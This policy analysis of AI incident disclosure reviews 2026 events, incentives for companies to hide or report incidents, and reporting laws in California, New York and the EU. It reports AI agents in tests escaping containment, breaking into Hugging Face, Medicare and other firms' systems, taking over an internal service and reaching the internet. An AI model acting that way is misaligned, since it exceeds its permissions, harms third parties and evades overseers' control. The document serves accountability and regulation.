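Anthropic began searching its own tests two days after OpenAI's statement of 21 July. By the end of the month, Irregular had notified the other developers whose models had encountered its faulty exercise. OpenAI's look-back review had found the Medicare breach by 12 August. According to a third article in Fortune (2026), agents' activity was discovered on 12 more websites after the wiki became public in September, and outsiders, not the companies, were uncovering the scale of the problem.

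Hugging Face deserves some, but perhaps not all, of the credit for this sequence. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI staff found the stolen credentials while following it up. They would probably have discovered the break-in even if Hugging Face had said nothing. The public announcement let the two companies match their evidence sooner and made it harder for OpenAI to keep the matter private.

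The sequence makes publication dates a bad guide to trends. Most of the events in the table that involved AI models had begun before Hugging Face's announcement, but the public learned of nearly all of them between July and October. A chart of disclosures by month would therefore show a sudden rise in model misbehavior in late summer, while a chart by event date would show a steadier run from January onwards. Even the second chart could be misleading, since developers may have searched recent records more thoroughly than old ones.

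### Whether leaks show worse events

The most damaging of these events was the break-in at Hugging Face, which both the victim and the developer announced. The wiki episode, which came out partly through leaks, took up some of a volunteer moderator's time and filled a little-used website with junk. The hacker who read OpenAI's messages in 2023 took something valuable but did no known harm to anyone outside the company. These cases therefore do not support the view that companies publish their minor failures and hide the serious ones, which would mean that leaks reveal worse events than voluntary reports do.

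Two leaks are too few to settle the question, and a larger sample might not settle it either, because leaked events can be milder on average than announced ones even when employees are more likely to leak severe events. Suppose a company has 100 events, of which ten are severe. It announces eight of the severe ones, because the victims would have noticed anyway, and nine of the 90 minor ones. That leaves two severe events and 81 minor ones hidden. Employees then leak one of the severe events and three of the minor ones. Only 25% of the leaked events are severe, compared with 47% of the announced ones (8 of 17), even though a hidden severe event was 13.5 times as likely to leak as a hidden minor one.

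The leaks do show worse conduct. Without them, the wiki episode would have looked like a strange event that OpenAI had overlooked. If the employees' account is accurate, the company knew about it and decided not to mention it. That is a reason to treat a developer's voluntary reports as incomplete, but it gives little indication of how dangerous the missing events are.

The comparison also cannot show how many events are missing. All of these cases reached the news, so they over-represent famous companies, government victims and strange stories. They exclude events that nobody detected and events that a developer found and kept secret. Victims cannot always supply the missing reports, because some, like Services Australia, learn of a breach from the developer.

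A company's absence from such a table is therefore weak evidence in its favour. Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and Google had known about it since July, but on 17 September Google would still have had no entry. Sabin describes it as one of the only leading developers that had not disclosed a security breach during testing. A reader might have concluded that Google's models or precautions were better than its rivals'.

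## Why companies disclose or stay silent

Google had known about Gemini's break-ins for seven or eight weeks when a newspaper asked about them. Outsiders don't know how the company made its decision, but comparing the consequences of disclosure and silence shows why a developer in that position might wait.

### The cost of disclosure and the cost of silence

A company that discloses an event gets bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, and its managers spend weeks answering questions. If it stays silent and nobody finds out, it avoids all of this. If somebody does find out, the company faces roughly the same consequences, plus a penalty for having hidden the event, such as a fine or a loss of trust.

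Suppose that disclosing a break-in at another firm would cost a developer $10 million, and that the extra penalty for hiding it would be $30 million. Discovery would then cost $40 million. If the chance of discovery is 60%, silence costs $24 million on average, so disclosure is cheaper. The two choices cost the same when the chance of discovery is 25%. In general, disclosure is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above

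D / (D + H)

where D is the cost of disclosing and H is the extra penalty for hiding.

Now suppose the developer learns that a safeguard was off for several months but finds no misuse. Disclosing this might cost only $2 million, but the penalty for hiding it would probably be smaller too. If that penalty is $6 million, the break-even chance of discovery is still 25%. The real chance is probably far lower, because there is no victim to complain and often no trace outside the company's records. At 2%, silence costs $160,000 on average, less than a tenth of the cost of disclosure. A regulator that relied on the penalty alone would have to raise it above $98 million to make disclosure cheaper than silence.

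Near misses differ in how easily outsiders could discover them. The State Department could have found the twenty visa applications in its own files, whereas an outsider had little chance of noticing that Anthropic's biological classifiers were off. Anthropic disclosed that gap anyway, so the chance of discovery clearly doesn't fully explain why companies disclose. Managers may feel a duty to disclose or want regulators to trust them later.

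### What happened to share prices after cyberattacks

Cyberattacks provide better evidence than AI incidents do, because outsiders have revealed many attacks that companies had kept quiet. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, studied 276 attacks on 156 listed companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider revealed it at least two days after the company learned of it. They separated these from attacks that outsiders revealed but the company treated as immaterial, or too small to matter to investors. The table shows how share prices moved relative to the market, starting one trading day before investors learned of the attack.

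| | Attacks | Change after 3 trading days | Change after 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Company withheld, outsider revealed | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Company treated as immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Only the falls after withheld attacks were statistically distinguishable from zero. Investors may have been punishing the companies for hiding the attacks, or the hidden attacks may have been worse. Amir and colleagues mainly argue that they were worse. Companies later put a figure on the damage in 32 of the disclosed or withheld cases. The damage averaged 1.81% of the company's market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones. The gap is large, but with so few cases it could be due to chance. Withheld attacks also scored higher on a severity index that covered every attack (4.92 against 4.32 out of 10), but this is only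 weak evidence.

It is less clear whether investors also punish the hiding itself. After adjustment for damage, share prices still fell about 2.3 percentage points more over three days when a company had withheld an attack than when the attack was immaterial. But companies that hide attacks may differ in other ways, so Amir and colleagues used differences between state laws. Companies incorporated in states with stricter disclosure rules withheld about 12% of attacks, compared with 19% elsewhere. An analysis based on this difference found no separate penalty for hiding, but its estimates were too erratic to show that investors forgive concealment. The effect was large and positive over three days and negative over a month.

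If they do forgive it, the extra penalty has to come from regulators, courts or customers. Without one, silence costs less than disclosure unless discovery is certain. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a summary by the same researchers, suggests that companies often call an attack immaterial when their real worry is being sued. Lawsuits follow almost every breach that becomes public, whoever reveals it, so a company can rarely avoid them unless the breach stays secret.

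Amir and colleagues also estimated how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose. In their model, investors who suspect a hidden attack mark the share price down a little. Managers gain by disclosing attacks that did less damage than this markdown implies and hiding those that did more. If damage is spread evenly, the worst attack that managers disclose lowers the share price by 1.44% over a month, twice as much as the average disclosed attack. Dividing this by the 3.56% fall after withheld attacks gives about 40%, so managers seem to disclose when investors already see about a 40% chance that the company is hiding an attack. Other assumptions in the study give anything from 20% to 69%. These figures measure suspicion, rather than the chance of discovery calculated earlier, but they also suggest that companies have little reason to disclose near misses, since investors seldom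 have a reason to suspect one.

The study covers only hidden attacks that eventually came out, and outsiders probably notice severe attacks more easily. The full set of hidden attacks may therefore be milder than these 47. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the incidents companies voluntarily disclose are typical of the ones they experience. The leaked AI cases did not show companies hiding their worst events, but there were far fewer than 47 of those cases.

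The companies that withheld attacks also had fewer stock analysts following them, about 10 on average compared with 14 for the companies that disclosed. Those that withheld attacks had also reported more weaknesses in their financial controls.

### What AI companies tell their investors

*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) looked for AI incidents in the reports that listed companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It matched 307 records from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 companies and searched each company's main filings for the following 12 months. The filings identified four of the incidents and mentioned a lawsuit or investigation that had followed three others. For 278, they contained only general warnings about the same kind of technology or harm, and for 22 they contained nothing related.

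These companies were not necessarily hiding anything. The incidents were already public, and the study did not include company websites or calls with investors. No general US rule required companies to report AI incidents in these filings, which only have to cover what is material to investors. Chincholikar and Chawla do not accuse any company of breaking the law.

Most of the incidents that companies disclosed had cost them money or put them in legal trouble. Zillow, a property website, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment linked to the restructuring of Cruise, its driverless-car company. None of the 57 generative AI errors or the 70 incidents involving misinformation and other content led to a specific disclosure.

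*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a larger study covering 1,901 incidents, found a similar pattern. It checked only whether a company's filings had mentioned the same type of risk as the incident, which is a much easier test to pass. Filings had mentioned the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

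Neither study measures how often companies disclose near misses, but these usually cost the company little, so they are even less likely to appear in a filing. The filings also leave out developers that are not publicly traded. In the data that Allmendinger and colleagues used, OpenAI had more incidents than any company that files these reports except Alphabet, Google's parent.

### How each remedy changes the comparison

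The table shows how several remedies would affect the hypothetical exposure with no known misuse. Each remedy changes how much the company loses by disclosing, how likely outsiders are to discover the event, or how much the company loses if they do.

| Remedy | Cost of disclosing | Chance of discovery | Cost if discovered | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2m | 2% | $8m | $0.16m | silence |
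| Confidential reporting | $0.5m | 2% | $8m | $0.16m | silence |
| Safe harbour | $1m | 2% | $8m | $0.16m | silence |
| Whistleblower protection | $2m | 10% | $8m | $0.8m | silence |
| Tenfold penalty for hiding | $2m | 2% | $62m | $1.24m | silence |
| Confidential reporting and whistleblower protection | $0.5m | 10% | $8m | $0.8m | disclosure |

When discovery is very unlikely, lowering the cost of disclosure and raising the chance of discovery together works much better than doing either alone. With different figures, one might be enough.

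**Confidential reporting** to a body that does not impose penalties avoids most of the bad publicity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has run a limited scheme since March 2025 for six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* says the scheme has led to concrete improvements at member firms but gives no figures. It argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better than compulsory reporting, because companies will share less if they fear penalties or lawsuits. That may be right, though the members would also bear the cost of any compulsory scheme. The scheme seems better suited to warnings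 about a new attack, which may threaten all six companies, than to admissions of a company's own mistakes, such as leaving a filter off.

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, mainly for security incidents. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by a pilot who once reported his own mistake to NASA, objects that the proposal has no public, non-commercial body in NASA's role. In a comment below the article, a reader points out that air traffic controllers can see a pilot's mistake on radar, while people outside an AI company usually depend on the company for evidence. Because a pilot is more likely to be caught, immunity for reporting is worth more to a pilot than to an AI company.

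**Legal privilege** lets a company withhold certain communications with its lawyers, and some investigations carried out for those lawyers, from people who sue it. In principle, this makes it safer to investigate candidly. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines its effects after cyberattacks. The researchers interviewed security teams, lawyers, investigators and insurers, according to Baker (2022) in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*. They found that lawyers became keener to limit what investigators put in writing after a court ordered a company to give its investigators' report to the people suing it, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). That makes it harder for both the company and others to prevent the next attack.

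Privilege can also discourage disclosure. *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, warns that a company may lose privilege over a document if it shares it with an outsider such as an insurer, and that US courts have increasingly narrowed the protection for investigation reports. A company may therefore learn more from a privileged investigation but have a stronger reason to keep the findings to itself.

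Companies' fear of lawsuits is reasonable. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) cites a March 2026 verdict that found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says companies are reluctant to record harms because opponents in court could obtain the records. He suggests that a company's own lawyers turn incidents into new engineering requirements without adding to its liability. Engineers would then fix the fault, but other developers would learn nothing from it unless the company also reported it.

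**A safe harbour** reduces or removes penalties for a company that reports promptly. GovAI recommends pilot schemes to encourage early and candid reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a version for companies that find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it. To give companies a reason to disclose, the protection has to lapse once an outsider finds the event. Otherwise a company could stay silent and claim the protection only if somebody found out.

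*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy institute IAPS, proposes protection from liability and, separately, something like a bond, which developers would pay upfront and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. The staged refunds would give developers a steady reason to file routine reports. They would do less to reveal a well-hidden event, because whoever held the money would not know that a report was missing.

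Some safe harbours protect outsiders instead. *FLARE-AI* (2026) discusses legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith and report them responsibly. This protection makes researchers more likely to discover flaws they can test from outside, but not a missing safeguard on a platform that only contractors can use.

Whistleblower protection raises the chance that an employee will reveal a hidden event. Suppose five people know about an exposure and each independently has a 0.4% chance of reporting it to an outsider. The chance that at least one reports it is about 2%. If protection against dismissal raises each person's chance to 2%, the combined chance rises to almost 10%. If 50 people knew, each with that same 2% chance, it would be about 64%. Real employees influence each other, and hundreds of people at OpenAI kept quiet about the 2023 breach for more than a year, so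 the true figures could be much lower.

Companies' own rules may do little to reassure employees who are considering raising concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's framework let any employee raise concerns but guaranteed neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation. The paper gave the framework a score of 25% on encouraging staff to speak up.

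**Penalties for concealment** work best when the duty to disclose is clear. In a follow-up study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade their company's shares on secret knowledge of a cyberattack when state law clearly required disclosure than when they had more discretion.

However, harsh penalties can discourage disclosure. In Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, business professor Timothy Laseter warns that companies may hide problems if reporting them automatically brings punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares AI incidents to product recalls, where companies need both a reason to come forward and a credible threat if they do not.

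A penalty for hiding known events can also discourage companies from looking for them. GovAI also recommends specifying what data developers must keep, which would help because an investigator could search the records later. A company would then gain less by not looking, and deleting the records would itself break the rules.

### Whether protection shields negligence

The main objection to these protections is that they could let careless companies escape punishment and keep the public ignorant. The reader who commented on CircleID's article doubts that lawmakers or voters would accept immunity for AI companies after the containment failures of 2026. The evidence on privilege shows the danger is real, since a protection meant to help companies get legal advice also led them to record and share less of what went wrong.

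Supporters reply that immunity can exclude recklessness and bad faith, and *Frontier AI Auditing* includes such exclusions. But a company often cannot tell in advance where a regulator will draw the line. A regulator could view Anthropic's eleven-month gap as an honest mistake with a label, or could decide it was reckless not to check the classifiers on a platform used by 50,000 people. A company that feared the second judgment might not report. Clear conditions would help, such as excluding anyone who knew about a gap and left it open, or who had already used the protection for a similar failure.

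Immunity is easiest to offer for near misses, because nobody has an injury to compensate. A regulator could waive its own fines for companies that report promptly and still let victims sue if harm came to light later. This would protect companies less than full immunity would, but the public could learn about near misses without denying compensation to anyone who was hurt.

Companies can report incidents confidentially and the lessons can still be published. A pilot writing for CircleID proposes confidential reports and public findings, with narrow, reviewable and time-limited exceptions. The company could correct errors but would not decide alone what was safe to publish. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to EU aviation rules that require incidents to be reported, reporters to be treated fairly and identifying details to be removed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes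 a government database that would collect anonymised reports and publish trends and advice.

Because there are few leading AI developers, removing a company's name from a report does little to hide which one is involved. Publishing findings in batches would help, as would describing the fault without details that identify the company. For example, "A label for internal traffic switched off a safety filter" would tell another developer what to check. That description would be less useful to customers deciding which company to trust, and no confidential system can fully meet their needs.

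### Why frank companies look more dangerous

A developer that publishes four incidents can look worse than a rival that publishes none, even if the rival has had more. Managers who expect to be judged this way have another reason to stay quiet. They can take a little reassurance from the share-price study, in which companies that disclosed attacks lost only 0.33% on average over three days. But these were probably the milder attacks, so the figure does not show that disclosing a serious one would lead to a similarly small loss.

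Readers can correct for some of this by estimating how many silent companies have something to report. Silence is good evidence of safety only where disclosure is common. Suppose 50 of 100 developers have a serious near miss in a given year, and 40% of those 50 disclose it. The other 30 are silent, along with the 50 developers that had nothing to disclose, so a silent developer has a 37.5% chance of having had a near miss (30 of 80). If 90% of those with a near miss disclosed it, the chance would be about 9% (5 of 55).

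The share of known events that a company reported before any outsider did is also a useful measure of its candour. A company that was first to report nine of its ten known events has a better record than one that was first to report one of two, even though its total is five times as high. The measure leaves out events that nobody revealed, so it works best for companies that many people are watching.

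Amir and colleagues draw on an older economic argument that managers do better to disclose bad news when investors know they are holding it back, because investors then assume the worst. Managers can hide bad news only while investors are unsure whether there is any. Customers and insurers could therefore reduce similar uncertainty about AI incidents by asking every developer, at fixed intervals, what it had searched, how well the search caught known cases and what it had found. A developer with a hidden near miss would then have to disclose it, refuse to answer or lie. One that had not searched would have to admit that, and customers could reasonably trust it less than a rival that had searched thoroughly and found four incidents.

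## Whether the law should require reports of events without harm

A statute can require developers to disclose information that they could decline to give customers and insurers. But so far, the statutes on AI incidents mostly apply after someone has suffered serious harm, and few clearly covered the events of 2026.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote from the law:

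1. Someone steals or alters a model's weights, or gains unauthorised access to them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

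The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the deception clause can apply before any harm occurs. Developers have 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

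New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, they shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition.

New York nearly had a broader law. The version that its legislature passed in June 2025 required reports of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. It also covered four kinds of event that might harm nobody, provided they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm:

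- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
- the theft or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model

The final text of New York's law replaced the earlier definition with California's. This added the deception clause but removed the clause on failed controls, the only one that clearly described a missing safeguard. The theft of model weights now counts as an incident only if somebody is hurt or a catastrophic risk materialises.

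The EU's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to one of four harms: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 73 sets deadlines of two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for the rest. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

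A code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, gives that phrase a meaning. It uses the same three deadlines and adds one of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. The European Commission's guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that it is not binding.

The US has no general federal rule requiring AI companies to report incidents. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that separate laws cover leaks of personal data. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed. China has had a reporting rule since 2023, but Wei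 and Heim describe it as a duty to report illegal content, which is a different problem.

### Two events under each set of rules

According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold. Three of the four definitions plainly do not fit, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic. The fourth, which covers deception, is less clear. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests probably would not apply. But someone would still have to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had merely gone unnoticed, and whether their behaviour showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Cotra's remark that the case felt more than halfway to an AI takeover suggests that informed people could disagree with the state on the second question.

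The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers was more directly connected to a catastrophic risk, since the classifiers are meant to stop people from getting help with weapons. It still falls outside California's definition, because a wrongly applied label caused it, no model deceived anyone, and the search found no harm. Under the incident rule, Anthropic could have closed the gap in April without reporting it.

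New York's 2025 text would probably have covered the breach as autonomous behaviour and the gap as a critical failure of technical controls. Any dispute over the gap would have been about whether it was evidence of increased risk. Anthropic raised its February risk rating from very low to low because of the gap, but it also concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. A regulator could have cited the higher rating, and Anthropic could have cited its conclusion in response. If the regulator had won, the state would have learned of the gap in April, about four months before the public did.

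In October, the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published a voluntary standard that does recognise near misses, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The standard defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. This is a wider use of "incident" than in earlier sections. A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

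The Hugging Face breach is clearly a control incident. Hoefer thinks the twenty visa applications look like one too. The classifier gap is not a control incident, and most likely not a control near-miss either, because the danger was that people would misuse a model, not that a model would exceed its instructions. The standard even excludes actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking. A rule written around rogue agents can therefore cover near misses thoroughly and still leave out a long exposure.

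| Rule | Deadline | Hugging Face breach | Eleven-month classifier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | no, according to state officials | no |
| RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | 72 hours | probably not, as the definition is much the same | no |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, never in force | 72 hours | probably | arguably |
| EU AI Act | without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | disputed, though OpenAI reported it | probably not |
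| US federal key practices | voluntary | yes, a control incident | probably not |

The laws in force also treat unknown harm much like no harm, so a company that searches badly and finds no harm will usually not have to report. The US health-data rule puts the burden of proof on an organisation that exposes patients' data, but no AI law in the table puts it on the developer.

### The dispute over European law

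OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta say the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the attack, which killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no obvious serious harm to property. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the breach was reportable, although future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidance supports their view of this breach, but a court could ignore it.

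A second uncertainty, raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment at all. The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, so a developer could argue that it does not cover an unreleased model. That argument would matter most in a case like the Medicare breach, which OpenAI attributed to an internal model still in training.

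OpenAI's choices show how much discretion the wording leaves companies. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed the company had filed no formal report on RubyGems. According to Euractiv, OpenAI had not reported the German wiki episode either, so the incident report that the Commission acknowledged on 7 September may have been about Hugging Face rather than the wiki. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads "serious" fairly narrowly. An official who saw only the formal reports would have known about one of these three events.

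According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. By mid-October, the EU was also investigating Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents matters most for near misses, because a company that must give a total cannot choose which events to mention, although it can still argue about what to count.

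In an open letter, a group of civil-society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament asks the Commission to follow up poor answers with evaluations, fines and finally removal from the market. They also complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

### The case for a mandate

GovAI's September 2026 brief argues that the present rules leave discovery to chance. The public learned of that year's events from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had broken into, and developers that chose to disclose them. None of these sources is dependable, and government evaluators and breached companies can only reveal events that leave traces outside the developer.

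Harm is also a poor criterion for deciding which events to learn from. If an agent reaches a company's systems during a test, its behaviour is just as informative when the company's defences prevent harm. The FDA already applies this reasoning in its rule on device malfunctions, which covers faults that could injure someone if they recurred.

Compulsory reports would matter most when one company's near miss could warn another, because the company that reports gains little from warning others. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries collect information on near misses as part of their monitoring, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

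GovAI accepts that a wider threshold would not be enough. Several of its seven recommendations address failures that the 2026 cases exposed. It recommends that reporting rules cover training, testing and internal use, where most of the known break-ins began. It also recommends that developers make it easier to attribute an agent's actions to the company that runs it, which Hugging Face could not do at first. It wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents and near misses, so that reviews do not depend on a developer's consent. EU law does not require such investigations. The other recommendations concern data preservation, a safe harbour for early and candid reports, and plans to fix each failure and share the lessons.

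A mandate, though, can only compel reports of events that somebody has noticed. The faulty exercise behind the Anthropic and Google break-ins had been causing trouble since at least January, and neither developer had noticed by early July. A legal duty to report near misses would have produced no report in those months. It might have encouraged the companies to search earlier, or discouraged them from searching if the penalties were harsh.

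### Objections, and how far a law can meet them

Critics can fairly say that "near miss" is too vague for a rule that carries penalties. Two careful engineers could see an agent reach the internet without permission and disagree about whether harm was reasonably foreseeable. The European experience suggests they would, since lawyers there disagree about even "serious incident", which refers to actual harm. Legislators could avoid much of this by listing the facts that trigger a report instead of asking for predictions. US aviation law does this for immediate reports. Operators must report accidents and some specific occurrences, such as a fire in flight, without having to estimate how likely the fire was to bring the aircraft down.

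Volume is a more serious problem if the rule is broad. OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by late September. If they sent a regulator 30,000 reports a year, basic processing would cost about $720,000 at the roughly $24 per report that NASA pays, which is trivial for a government. But investigating each report for 40 hours would take 1.2 million hours, or a year's work for about 700 people. The regulator would therefore investigate only a small share of the reports, and its value would depend on how well it chose them.

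Reports can also help attackers. Attackers would want to steal a file listing every safeguard missing at every leading developer, and a 72-hour deadline may require a developer to report a gap before fixing it. The developer could first report the type of safeguard and the number of people affected, then report the technical cause after the repair. This would reduce the danger but not remove it, because knowing which developer has a gap is useful to an attacker.

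Reporting duties weigh more heavily on small firms. A start-up might have to take its only security engineer off other work to comply, while a company with thousands of employees can assign a team. California's SB 53 already requires only companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish risk assessments. But a company's size is a weak guide to the danger. Matias and Zhang point to a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto, which showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading program that adapts to each device. They argue that rules based on computing power cannot account for agents, and would rather base them on a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They also want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, because the developer of an openly released model often cannot see what happens to it. That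 would bring in many more small firms, so they recommend making reports cheaper to file.

A mandate could also make reports less candid because, as Hoefer notes, the most useful details would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. If a law made every near miss reportable to an agency that can impose fines, companies would probably comply by having lawyers write short reports.

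Other industries deal with this by running more than one reporting system. Wei and Heim studied nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They suggest that governments may need several systems with one aim each, because a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability. For example, a voluntary channel modelled on aviation could support learning, while a separate one could lead to audits. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. Overlapping channels can also fill each other's gaps. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA's main system and at least ten smaller sources together captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft.

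A voluntary channel below a compulsory threshold would answer several of the objections, since vague and minor events would carry no penalty. Whether AI developers would use it is uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum's scheme has existed since 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of its use were unclear. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reports that OpenAI launched its own reporting framework in September and disclosed six more incidents with it. This is a real gain from voluntary reporting, but it came within days of the RubyGems findings and the news about the wiki, when staying silent would have hurt OpenAI more than usual.

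### Testing a design with three tiers

CSET proposed a mixture of compulsory and voluntary reporting in March 2024. A version for near misses and exposures could require developers to report harm and severe near misses individually, and large exposures as periodic totals. Reporting anything else would be voluntary.

The first tier needs factual triggers. A severe near miss might be any event in which an AI system entered or acted on someone else's system without permission, took control of its developer's own systems, or continued after staff tried to stop it. The deadline could be 72 hours after anyone at the company notices the event, as in New York.

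For the second tier, suppose a developer must report every three months on any safeguard that its published safety policy relies on and that was missing for more than seven days or more than 100,000 exchanges. Both limits are necessary. In a service with 100 million exchanges a day, a one-hour gap affects about 4 million exchanges, even though it is far shorter than seven days. The contractors' misuse of Anthropic's API key involved only a few people, but it lasted more than seven days.

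The table applies these invented rules to events from 2026. The reports would go to a regulator, so their dates can't be compared directly with the dates of public announcements.

| Event | Tier | Report due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages and reach the internet, late May | voluntary | never | an internal team knew |
| Agents take control of an internal OpenAI service, found 5 July | compulsory | 8 July | public learned in August |
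| Hugging Face breach, linked to OpenAI on 20 July | compulsory | 23 July | OpenAI announced it on 21 July |
| Medicare breach, recorded by 12 August | compulsory | by 15 August | Services Australia told on 10 September |
| Gemini's break-ins, known in late July | compulsory | by early August | public on 18 September |
| Classifier gap, closed in April | periodic total | end of July | public on 14 August |

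The first tier works well for the Medicare and Gemini cases, where the developers had the facts and waited. It works less well for the Hugging Face case, because a report on 8 July would have reached a regulator about three days before the agents compromised the company's production systems, leaving officials very little time to understand the problem and intervene. A rule requiring developers to verify their containment before restarting tests would have been more useful, because OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July. The federal key practices now recommend this check.

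The design's weakest point is its handling of the warning signs in late May. Reporting them would be voluntary, and a mandatory rule would have to cover every agent that reached the internet without permission, which might again produce too many reports. An internal duty to report such signs to a named safety official might be a better remedy. OpenAI's leaders did not know in July what one of their teams had seen in May, so this duty could have helped without any report to the government.

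If reports were due a month after each quarter ends, the second tier would have revealed the classifier gap only about two weeks before Anthropic did. Its main benefit is that it would also cover developers that would never have published such a gap.

Periodic totals are of little use without denominators. Suppose three gaps in one quarter leave 36 million of a developer's 12 billion exchanges unprotected, or 0.3%. In the next quarter, five gaps leave only 6 million unprotected, or 0.05%. Exposure has fallen to a sixth of its previous level even though the number of gaps has risen. The developer should give these figures separately for each safeguard, because a missing filter for rude language is not comparable to a missing filter for weapons. It should also state how much of the unprotected traffic it searched.

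A company could still report shorter windows by claiming not to know when a gap opened. To prevent this, the rule could count from the last date the company can show that the safeguard worked. Testing filters every month would then add at most about a month to any window, while testing once a year could add almost a year. This would give developers a reason to test and keep records.

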